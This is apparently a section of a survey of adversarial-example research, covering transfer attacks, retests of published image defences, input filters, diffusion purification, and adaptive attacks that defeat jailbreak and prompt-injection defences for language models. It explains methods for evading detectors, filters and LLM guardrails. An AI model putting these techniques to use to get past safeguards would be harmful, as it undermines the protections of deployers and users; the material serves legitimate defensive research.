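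They also measured the distance from each image to the boundary where a model's answer changes. In the direction of an attack on a fully connected network, that distance averaged 1.64, and the boundary of a second network was only 0.32 further. An attacker who changes an image slightly more than is needed to fool the surrogate will therefore usually fool the target too. Most pairs of models also had boundaries close together in random directions and in the direction of a real image from another class. The models had therefore learned generally similar boundaries, not just similar ones in the directions that attackers use.

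Some transferable attacks don't need a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues separately averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in a set of digit images, then moved each image along the difference between the two averages. The digits stayed readable, but a linear model's accuracy fell from 98% to 39%, and a fully connected network's from 99% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell only to 76%.

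Adversarial examples don't always transfer, however. The same study trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, to tell 3s from 7s. More than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then set two central pixels in every image to have the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit, but only the quadratic model could use it. Both models remained easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one no longer affected the other. An attacker could still fool both by combining the two changes.

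### Aligned gradients and smooth surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the idea of similar models into a number. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at an image and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. Their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

R is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the change is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient for a Euclidean distance ε raises the target's loss by about

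ε · ‖g‖ · R

The same result holds for a white-box attacker with R equal to 1, so R is the fraction of the white-box effect that remains after transfer.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, the target's loss has gradient (3, 4), and the attacker can make a change of length at most 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so a white-box attacker can raise the loss by 0.5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) has an alignment of 24/25, or 0.96. Its attack changes the pixels by (0.08, 0.06) and raises the target's loss by 0.48. A surrogate with gradient (4, −3) produces the change (0.08, −0.06). The first pixel adds 0.24 to the target's loss and the second subtracts 0.24, so the loss stays the same. If the target's gradient were only (0.3, 0.4), even a perfectly aligned surrogate would raise the loss by only 0.05.

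Under the usual per-value budget, only the signs of the gradient matter, so the surrogate gradient (4, 3) works exactly as well as the target's own gradient, which has the same signs. For large images, the alignment doesn't have to be high either. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so an alignment of 0.2 would show that two models share a great deal. It would also be enough for the attack to transfer wherever a fifth of the white-box effect changes the answer.

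Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s and to detect Android malware. They trained two versions of each kind, a flexible one and one kept simple during training. The attacker trained surrogates on separate data and never queried the target. Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's came closer to the white-box success rate. The simple versions also made better surrogates on average, even with a fifth of the training data. A flexible model's loss has many small peaks that depend on its particular training sample, so an attack that climbs one of them may not raise another model's loss. A simple model's loss is smoother and closer to what other models have learned, but attacks on smooth surrogates need larger changes to the input.

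These were small models by current standards, and the formula assumes small changes. An attacker can't calculate R without the target's gradient, so the formula is more useful for explaining transfer than for planning an attack.

### Where the explanations disagree

Alignment and overlap describe the geometry of transfer and are compatible with almost any cause. In the linear account, the cause is how networks are built, while in the fragile-feature account it is the features available in the data. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by changing only the data. They rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training image to keep the features that an adversarially trained network used and remove most others. A new network trained normally on these images had a robust accuracy of 48% against changes of Euclidean length 0.25, compared with 4% for the same design trained on the original images. Both networks were equally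 linear by design, so linearity can't be the whole explanation. Full adversarial training reached 82%, so the data don't fully explain it either.

The choice of surrogate also tests the fragile-feature and smoothness accounts. On the simplest reading of the fragile-feature account, a network trained to ignore fragile features should be a poor surrogate because its attacks would have none to exploit, whereas the smoothness account predicts that it should be a good one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that robust classifiers make better surrogates than ordinary ones, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. The paper still explains this through fragile features, but proposes that they respond to small patterns that usually occur inside larger, visible ones, so an attack on the large pattern also disturbs the small one. The result counts against a strict separation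 between features that people can see and features that only models use.

### Several surrogates and varied views

If transfer depends on what models share, an attacker should look for a change that works on several of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, introduced attacks that optimise one image against a group of surrogates. The usual version minimises the average loss over T surrogates f₁ to f_T, where t is the answer that the attacker wants:

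min over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of (1/T) · Σ L(fᵢ(x′), t)

Suppose every model's gradient consists of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and the private parts are unrelated. A single surrogate's gradient then has an alignment of 0.10 with a new target's gradient. Averaging the gradients of T surrogates leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the private part by a factor of √T, so nine surrogates reach about 0.22 and 64 reach about 0.30. The limit is 0.32, because the surrogates' gradients contain no information about the target's private part.

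When the attacker has few surrogates, varied views of the image serve the same purpose. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that randomly resize and pad the image at each step, shift it, dim it by repeated halving or mix in pieces of other pictures. A change that works only at one exact position or scale probably exploits a quirk of the surrogate, and these methods filter out such changes. Zhang and colleagues compare making an attack to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and the target as the test data. An attack can overfit its surrogate, so many newer methods look for adversarial examples around which the surrogate's loss stays high. The attack in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combined varied views with four undefended surrogates and fooled eight defences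 of the time in 82% of cases on average.

A different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured what more surrogates add. They drew groups of 1 to 64 from a pool of 64 image classifiers and attacked seven classifiers outside the pool. The attacks were targeted, with a budget of 8/255, and used 100 images and five target labels such as "cat" and "ship". The attack success rate followed

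success rate = α · log T + C

where α and C depend on the target model and the label. Each doubling of the group adds the same number of points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains as much as going from one to two. The rule has to break down before success reaches 100%, and results for small groups depended heavily on which surrogates the draw happened to include. The pool was also less varied than its size suggests, because all the models had learned from the same collection of photographs.

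Simply averaging the surrogates' gradients fails when there are many surrogates. As the 2024 team added more, the gradients increasingly cancelled out until the average was close to zero and the attack stalled. The team avoided this by favouring changes on which the surrogates' gradients agree. The logarithmic rule also held for attacks on purifiers and adversarially trained networks, whose resistance is covered in later sections.

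An attacker who can query the target can improve one surrogate instead of collecting more. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, train a small surrogate on the target's answers to the image under attack and 299 similar ones. They attack the surrogate and try the result on the target. If it fails, they add the target's answer to the training data, narrow the search and repeat. They prove that this succeeds within a fixed number of rounds under certain assumptions, including that the surrogate confidently reproduces every answer it was trained on. The assumptions must also exclude targets with no adversarial example within the budget, since no attack could succeed against them.

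### Where transfer is weak

Targeted attacks transfer much less easily than untargeted ones. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found that, with large models and a large dataset, untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted examples from existing methods almost never produced the chosen answer on another model. A large share of targeted examples transferred only when the attack used several surrogates. An untargeted attack only has to move an image across the nearest decision boundary, which is often in the same place for both models. A targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular class, which may be far away and shaped differently in each model. The difficulty shrinks when the two networks have the same design and there are only ten classes, as Nakkiran's 52.1% result shows.

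The contrast is sharper for vision-language models. The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues used ordinary classifiers as surrogates to make adversarial images, then tested the images on three vision-language models. An attack succeeded only if the model described the object the attacker had chosen, and a second model rejected any image that looked too distorted. Images made with only a few surrogates rarely succeeded, but the success rate again rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates.

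Attacks meant to change how a model behaves may not transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make models comply with harmful requests, and tested them across more than 40 models. The images worked on the models they were made for, including groups of models attacked together, but hardly at all on others, even those with the same image-processing part or language model. Transfer partly succeeded only between near-copies, such as two stages in the training of one model.

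*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta et al., 2025) proposes that transfer depends on whether an attack exploits input features that models share or the way one model arranges its internal values. A change to the input reaches every model in the same form. But two networks can give identical answers while arranging their internal values quite differently, so a change that works through one network's internal values may have no effect in the other. An attack that makes a classifier mistake a dog for a cat exploits features that many models have learned from similar pictures. A vision-language model converts an image into internal values that its language model then processes, and an image attack that gets it to answer harmful requests exploits its particular arrangement of those values. In support, the paper reports attacks on the internal values of image classifiers and language models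 that succeeded on the original model but failed to transfer. It also reports that such attacks can transfer between vision-language models whose internal values are arranged similarly enough, which fits Schaeffer's exception for near-copies.

### When a transferable attack must exist

Głuch and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, asked whether transfer has to happen for some tasks. They describe attack and defence as a game between players who have limited computing time and can draw examples of the same task. They prove that every classification task an efficient learner can solve allows at least one of a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack. The watermark lets a model's owner produce test inputs that a thief using the stolen model will get wrong, but that someone who trained a model independently can answer. The defence answers attack inputs correctly or flags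 them, and rarely flags ordinary ones. The transferable attack efficiently produces inputs that fool every efficient defender and that no efficient defender can tell from ordinary data.

They used homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, to construct a task with a transferable attack. They also proved that any task with a transferable attack can serve as a building block for cryptography, so very simple tasks can't have such an attack. Tasks with a low VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, always have a defence.

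The theorem's transferable attack must defeat every efficient model, including models trained specifically to resist it, whereas the attacks on photographs in the experiments above succeed on some models and fail on others. Instead of setting a perturbation budget, the theorem requires that no efficient test can tell attack inputs from ordinary data. A slightly altered photograph can stay within the budget and still fail this requirement if a detector picks up the alteration. Nobody has established which of the three possibilities holds for recognising photographs.

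## Published defences retested by attackers who know them

A detector that reliably recognised altered images would be useful even if the classifier still misread them. By 2017, seven papers had proposed ten such detectors, and some caught nearly every example made with the simple attacks then in common use. Carlini and Wagner retested all ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), using attacks designed for each. Retests of newer defences followed in 2018 and 2020. The designers had tested each generation more carefully than the last, but most of the defences still failed.

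### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. One did not know that a detector was present, one knew its design but not its weights or exact training data, and one knew everything. All three used a strong attack that searches for the smallest input change needed to produce a chosen wrong answer.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the attacker who knew nothing about them. One, which examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Against the fully informed attacker, five of the ten gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

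The informed attacker usually merged the classifier and the detector into a single function, with "flagged" as one more category to avoid, and then searched for a change that fooled both at once. One defence trained a network to put adversarial examples in a separate category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the examples from an attacker who did not know about it. The informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. Keeping the weights secret barely helped, since an attacker who trained a surrogate model on separate data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed for a transfer attack on an undefended network.

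Another detector relied on a clear statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial images of digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image, where nearly every pixel of an ordinary digit is exactly zero and standard attacks leave faint marks. They could detect no difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such blank border.

The best of the ten detectors ran the network 30 times with different neurons randomly switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. It caught 95% of the uninformed attacker's examples on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. For their second attack, they looked for changes that produced the chosen answer across many random versions of the network, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as for an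 undefended network, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

### Gradient masking and its remedies

By the following year, many designers were testing their defences against strong white-box attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences just accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without mathematical proof, and seven relied on gradient masking. The new attacks completely defeated six of those seven, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when each defence was used alone, and partly defeated the other.

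Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence's design can make gradients useless without removing the errors, and a remedy for each.

The gradient may be missing or wrong, which they call shattered. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the rounded image g(x) is still close to the original x. The attacker can therefore run the real defence to get the model's answer, and ignore the rounding only when computing the gradient:

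∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), at the point z = g(x)

Each step of the attack then points in a slightly wrong direction, but the errors matter little over many steps. If the operation that blocks the gradient changes the input too much to ignore, the attacker replaces it in the gradient calculation with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to about 8/255. In their own tests, however, examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one unless the white-box attack is flawed. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% by using a smooth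 substitute for the encoding. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The network had been trained on examples from a weak attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one.

In a randomised defence, the gradient changes every time the attacker computes it. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off a random selection of neurons on each run. Its designers had tested it with a single step along a single gradient. The remedy is to average the gradient over k runs, with fresh randomness r in each:

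(1/k) · Σ ∇fᵣ(x)

Averaging over several runs tends to cancel the random parts and leave the direction that works for most versions of the network. Averaging ten runs at each step reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget. Accuracy stayed below 10% even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misread the image ten times out of ten.

Gradients can also vanish or explode in defences, mainly purifiers, that process an image many times before classifying it, because the gradient is a product with one factor for each round. Over 50 rounds, factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, and factors of 1.5 multiply it by more than 600 million. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the processing, g, leaves unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and adjusts z.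 The gradient then passes through h and the classifier, but not through the 50 rounds.

Designers can check for gradient masking without inventing a new attack. A one-step attack should not beat one that takes many steps, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. Allowing larger changes to the image should raise the attack success rate, and allowing unlimited changes should bring it to 100%, since the attacker could then replace the image entirely. If a defence fails any of these checks, its reported robustness probably comes from a weak attack. The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

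### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third had by 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reduced the accuracy of every one using only well-known techniques. Twelve of the teams that designed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

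One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the largest values (the top 10% in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the designers claimed a robust accuracy of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Their white-box attacks took only 20 to 40 steps, and their black-box tests used only transfer attacks.

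Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss rose and fell erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. When they plotted the loss close to an image, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient gave only the slope of the stretch the image was on, with no information about the loss beyond the next jump.

They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area. At each step they made 20,000 copies of the image, added random noise about the size of the budget to each, and averaged the results. After a hundred steps, or about two million evaluations per image, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defence had made adversarial training less effective, as thermometer encoding had.

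Another of the thirteen defences masked its gradients by accident. It took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. These two operations cancel out mathematically, but on a computer they make the gradients unstable, and removing them broke the defence.

Even with usable gradients, an attack can fail if it optimises the wrong objective. *The Odds are Odd* proposes a detector that adds random noise to an image and flags it if the classifier's scores shift unusually far. The paper claims that this detects 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. PGD makes the network abnormally confident in its wrong answer, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the decision boundary that noise reverses the answer. The detector catches both kinds of example, and running either attack for longer doesn't help.

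Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the image under attack until its scores matched those of the ordinary one. The detector then caught only 17% of the altered images. When they also averaged over the noise, its detection rate fell to zero, below its false-alarm rate on ordinary images. With a good attack loss, a better value always means a stronger attack on the whole defence.

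In a third case, the defence relied on random sampling inside the classifier, which misclassified a given unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker needed only to keep submitting the same image to eventually get a wrong answer.

All these accuracies are upper bounds. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original tests were inadequate, so they did not try to reduce every defence's accuracy to zero. They also accepted that some of the ideas behind the defences might improve robustness if designers implemented and tested them better. The same caution applies to the defences that survived. For example, the 47% for adversarial training is its accuracy under the best attack that Athalye and colleagues could find in 2018.

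### Why a black-box attack can succeed where gradients fail

The k-Winners-Take-All paper assumes that a defence able to resist gradient attacks will also resist attackers with less information. Tramèr and colleagues give a simple counterexample. If an undefended network's output scores are rounded to, say, three decimal places, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD fails. An attacker who can only send queries can still change the image a little, see the score for the correct answer fall from 0.912 to 0.905, and keep the change. The rounding barely affects this query attack, which an attacker with the weights could use too.

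Transfer attacks are also a weak test. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best usually succeed less than half the time, because the surrogate has to resemble the target closely. These attacks therefore cannot disprove a claimed robust accuracy of about 50% or less, such as the one for k-Winners-Take-All.

A successful white-box attack also does not measure the risk from black-box attackers. If attackers need the weights to evade the detector from *The Odds are Odd*, a company that keeps its weights secret might still benefit from it. Mahmood and colleagues tested this possibility.

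### Nine defences against black-box attackers of different strengths

The nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested included k-Winners-Take-All, *The Odds are Odd* and two others from the 2020 retest. The attacker did not know the target's weights but had a share of its training images, which the researchers varied from 1% (500 images for CIFAR-10) to 100%. The attacker sent these images to the target, trained a surrogate on the answers, and used the surrogate to make adversarial examples.

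The table shows the share of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that failed to fool each system. The examples come from the attack that worked best on the undefended network. An example that the defence flags counts as a failure for the attacker.

| Attacker's share of the training data | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All | The Odds are Odd | Buffer Zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 89.7% | 99.3% |
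| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% | 61.1% | 94.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% | 58.8% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% | 57.8% | 92.6% |

k-Winners-Take-All did worse than no defence at every strength. Most of the other defences in the study stayed fairly close to the undefended network or fell below it. The attacker also gained from being able to query. With all the training data but no queries, the attacker's examples failed on the undefended network 38.4% of the time, compared with 25.9% when the surrogate learned from the target's answers.

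Only *The Odds are Odd* and Buffer Zones gained more than 25 points on CIFAR-10. Buffer Zones gives differently transformed copies of the image to several networks, eight in the version shown, and flags the image unless they all agree. Its score fell as the attacker got stronger, but the undefended network's score fell faster, so its advantage over no defence grew from 20 points against the weakest attacker to 67 against the strongest. A designer who reports only the gain can therefore make the same defence look minor or impressive by choosing the attacker.

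Buffer Zones lowered clean accuracy by about 17 points and *The Odds are Odd* by 21. On a second dataset, of clothing pictures, the average gain from *The Odds are Odd* was only 2.3 points.

The good results also need a harder test. Both defences can flag an image instead of classifying it, and the attacker discarded flagged images when training the surrogate. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether learning from those images would have helped the attacker. They also left out attacks that rely on queries alone. Three of the four researchers had helped design Buffer Zones, so an attack by an independent team would be more convincing.

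### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for language models have a similar history. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to answer requests that its developer has forbidden, and others to stop prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in material that the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of these defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic automated attack with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used automated attacks that adjusted to each defence and had far more computing power.

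| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
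| Hidden check on the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| Hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often against some of the same defences, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Against MELON, a persistent search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full details of its design, so keeping the design secret would have stopped only a minority of the attacks.

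Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. The participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as a success if any of them solved it. Still, the result is the opposite of the usual one for images, where simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people can. Testers of language models therefore cannot rely on automated attacks alone.

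The success rates are not comparable across defences, because each test followed the methods of the original paper. They also don't account for the resources the attacker used. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing power, and for most of the filters the search had access to the filter's confidence score. A casual attacker would do worse. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one limited layer of protection because they block unsophisticated attacks.

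### Can a program do the retesting?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they tested. This is a good reason to doubt a fixed program that runs the same attacks on every defence, but a weaker reason to doubt an AI agent that can read a paper, study the code and write a new attack for each one.

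*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can break published defences. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers, and 24 more from a self-study course that rewrites published defences to be as easy to analyse as possible. In the March 2025 version, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations. The version presented at ICML later that year reported a higher figure for the real defences, 37%.

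Even the first result counts against a strict reading of the 2020 claim, since agents broke some real defences without human help. Agents scored higher on the exercises, which suggests that untidy research code was part of the difficulty. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. Models have advanced a great deal since 2025, so these percentages probably understate what current agents can do.

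Any collection of retested defences has to be very selective. To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and picked out 211 varied defences with public code, but they could get only 46 of them to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They also warn that a success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

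The manual retests were selective in other ways. The 2020 team wanted one example of each idea, and the 2018 team used papers accepted at a single conference. Researchers seldom think breaking one defence is worth a paper, so published attacks tend to cover several defences that share a weakness. Researchers have even less to publish when an attack fails. By 2025, more than thirty peer-reviewed defences had failed under later analysis, but nobody knows what share of all published defences would also fail.

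## Experiments on input sanitisation

White-box attacks defeated several forms of input sanitisation in the 2018 and 2020 retests. Later experiments also tested filters and purifiers against attackers who know less, including some who don't know which filter is running or whether there is one.

### What each filter removes

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. With 4 bits, the 16 levels are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. Suppose an attacker can change each value by up to 8. Raising a pixel from 100 to 108 does not change the output, because both values round to 102. Raising a pixel from 108 to 116 moves the output from 102 to 119, so the rounding more than doubles the change.

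If pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, a change of 8 crosses a rounding boundary 8 times in 17, and each crossing moves the rounded value by 17. The average change after rounding is therefore still 8, but it is concentrated in fewer pixels. An attacker who knows about the rounding can also pick pixels next to a boundary, where a change of 1, from 110 to 111, changes the rounded value by 17.

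A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. In an area where every value is 100, the filter resets a single pixel raised to 108 back to 100. If the attacker raises five of the nine to 108, the middle value becomes 108 and the change survives. The filter therefore removes isolated specks but not broader patches, and it also erases thin lines that belong to the picture.

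JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the fine ones. This removes faint, fine patterns, but a small change to a strength near a rounding boundary can move the rounded value a whole step, as it can for a pixel under bit-depth reduction.

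Total-variation smoothing looks for a new image z that stays close to the input x but has fewer differences between neighbouring pixels:

min over z of ‖z − x‖² + λ · Σ |zᵢ − zⱼ|

The sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. The smoothing removes small scattered differences because they add to the sum and flattening them moves z only slightly away from x. It keeps a strong edge because removing it would move z too far. Much of a change that covers a wide area or follows an existing edge can also remain, because such a change adds little to the sum.

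Learned purifiers replace these fixed rules with a neural network. ComDefend compresses and rebuilds the image, and DISCO predicts a clean value for each pixel from a learned description of its surroundings. Diffusion purifiers add random noise and then remove it.

### Why early tests looked good

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total-variation smoothing and other transformations on large photographs. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker knew the classifier but not the transformation, and 90% when the attacker had no access to the classifier. Neither kind of attacker had prepared for a transformation, so the tests measured how well transformations disrupt changes designed for a different system. The following year, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated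 this defence and others.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about the filter. They put JPEG compression in front of an ordinary classifier and limited perturbations to 4/255. Accuracy was 70.3% without an attack and 65.7% under an attack computed on the classifier alone. It fell to 5.2% when the attacker ran the real JPEG but computed gradients through a network trained to imitate it. In a smaller test with 400 attack steps and a differentiable version of JPEG, accuracy was 0.3%.

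One learned compressor, Hyperprior, seemed much stronger, with 78.8% accuracy under a white-box attack that used its own gradients. An attack using the imitation network reduced accuracy to 1.0%, showing that the earlier result was due to gradient masking. Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers had barely changed the white-box result, so those gradients gave the attacker almost no information.

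### Six filters in front of commercial models

Filters now give only partial protection even in the defender's easiest case, a transfer-only attacker who hasn't prepared for the filter. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters with six commercial vision-language models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Each attack altered a photograph so that the commercial model would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. The attacker computed the changes on five open surrogate models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attempt succeeded if a language model judged the commercial model's description of the altered photograph similar enough to its description of the chosen picture.

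The comparison covered a new attack by Jia's team and two earlier ones, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-Attack-V2. The table shows the average success rate across the six models.

| Filter | Jia's attack | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% | 63.8% |
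| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| 4-bit depth | 77.8% | 60.5% | 50.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7% | 56.7% | 49.5% |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 60.5% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| DISCO | 58.7% | 38.2% | 29.7% |

Every filter weakened every attack, and DISCO, the best filter, cut the success of M-Attack-V2 by more than half. But the newest attack nearly cancelled that benefit, succeeding through DISCO almost as often as M-Attack-V2 did with no filter. Against the newest attack, DISCO was less than two points better than a simple median filter. The weak result for 4-bit depth fits the arithmetic above, because at this budget a pixel can move by 16, and a move of that size crosses a rounding boundary 16 times in 17.

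The absolute success rates are probably too high. Each figure comes from 100 pairs of pictures per model, and when Jia and colleagues ran their attack without filters on 1,000 pairs, the average was 75.0%, not 85.5%. But the figures also understate the harm, because an attack that a filter stops from producing the chosen description may still make the model describe the photograph wrongly, and this appears in the table as a failed attack. The attackers also prepared their images without using the filters, which an adaptive attacker would use.

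### Attacks optimised over varied views

At each step, Jia's attack makes five copies of the image at brightness levels from a quarter to four times the original. It scales the red, green and blue values in each copy by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, then averages the gradients from all five. A filtered image is another altered view, and a change that works across many views can't depend on exact pixel values, which are what filters disturb most.

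Zhao and colleagues analysed the averaging for random crops of an image. As with several surrogates, averaging keeps the part of the gradient that all crops share and shrinks the parts peculiar to each. If σ² is the variance from a single crop and ρ is the average correlation between the peculiar parts, the variance after averaging K crops is at most

σ²/K + ρσ² · (K − 1)/K

Suppose ρ is 0.1. Averaging over 10 crops reduces the variance to 19% of its original value, and 100 crops reduce it only to about 11%, so the first ten provide most of the benefit. Averaging can help even when crops overlap heavily, because their gradients can still be almost unrelated. Many vision models cut an image into a fixed grid of square patches, so a small shift changes the contents of every patch.

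The same sensitivity can make ordinary preprocessing an obstacle to transfer. A face-recognition system first finds the face, then crops and resizes it. If the target's face detector draws a slightly different box from the surrogate's, this step shifts and rescales the attacker's changes. The mismatch gives some accidental protection, but an attacker can include varied crops and sizes in the optimisation.

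The evidence that varied views help an attack survive filtering is indirect. Without the brightness and colour variations, the success rate of Jia's attack fell from 85.5% to 67.5%, but Jia and colleagues measured this with no filter in place. M-Attack-V2 also averages over ten crops, but still lost more than half its success under DISCO. The newest attack may survive filtering partly because it starts with a larger margin. It also matches small regions of the altered image to regions of the chosen picture, which added 16 points to its success rate without a filter.

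### Diffusion purification and its retests

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing random noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) turned this into a purifier called DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It first mixes the input x with noise:

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a starts at 1 and falls as the purifier adds more noise, which should mask the attacker's small change. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Because it was trained on ordinary images, it should rebuild an ordinary image.

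Nie's team reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under an attack budget of 8/255. Their attack approximated the gradients because computing them through the whole purifier takes a great deal of memory. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces the later tests. In 2023 Lee and Kim used full gradients, averaged over the purifier's randomness, and measured 46.84%. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports 45.83% under a longer attack, with 200 steps and 20 random runs per step. Doubling the steps or the runs did not lower accuracy further.

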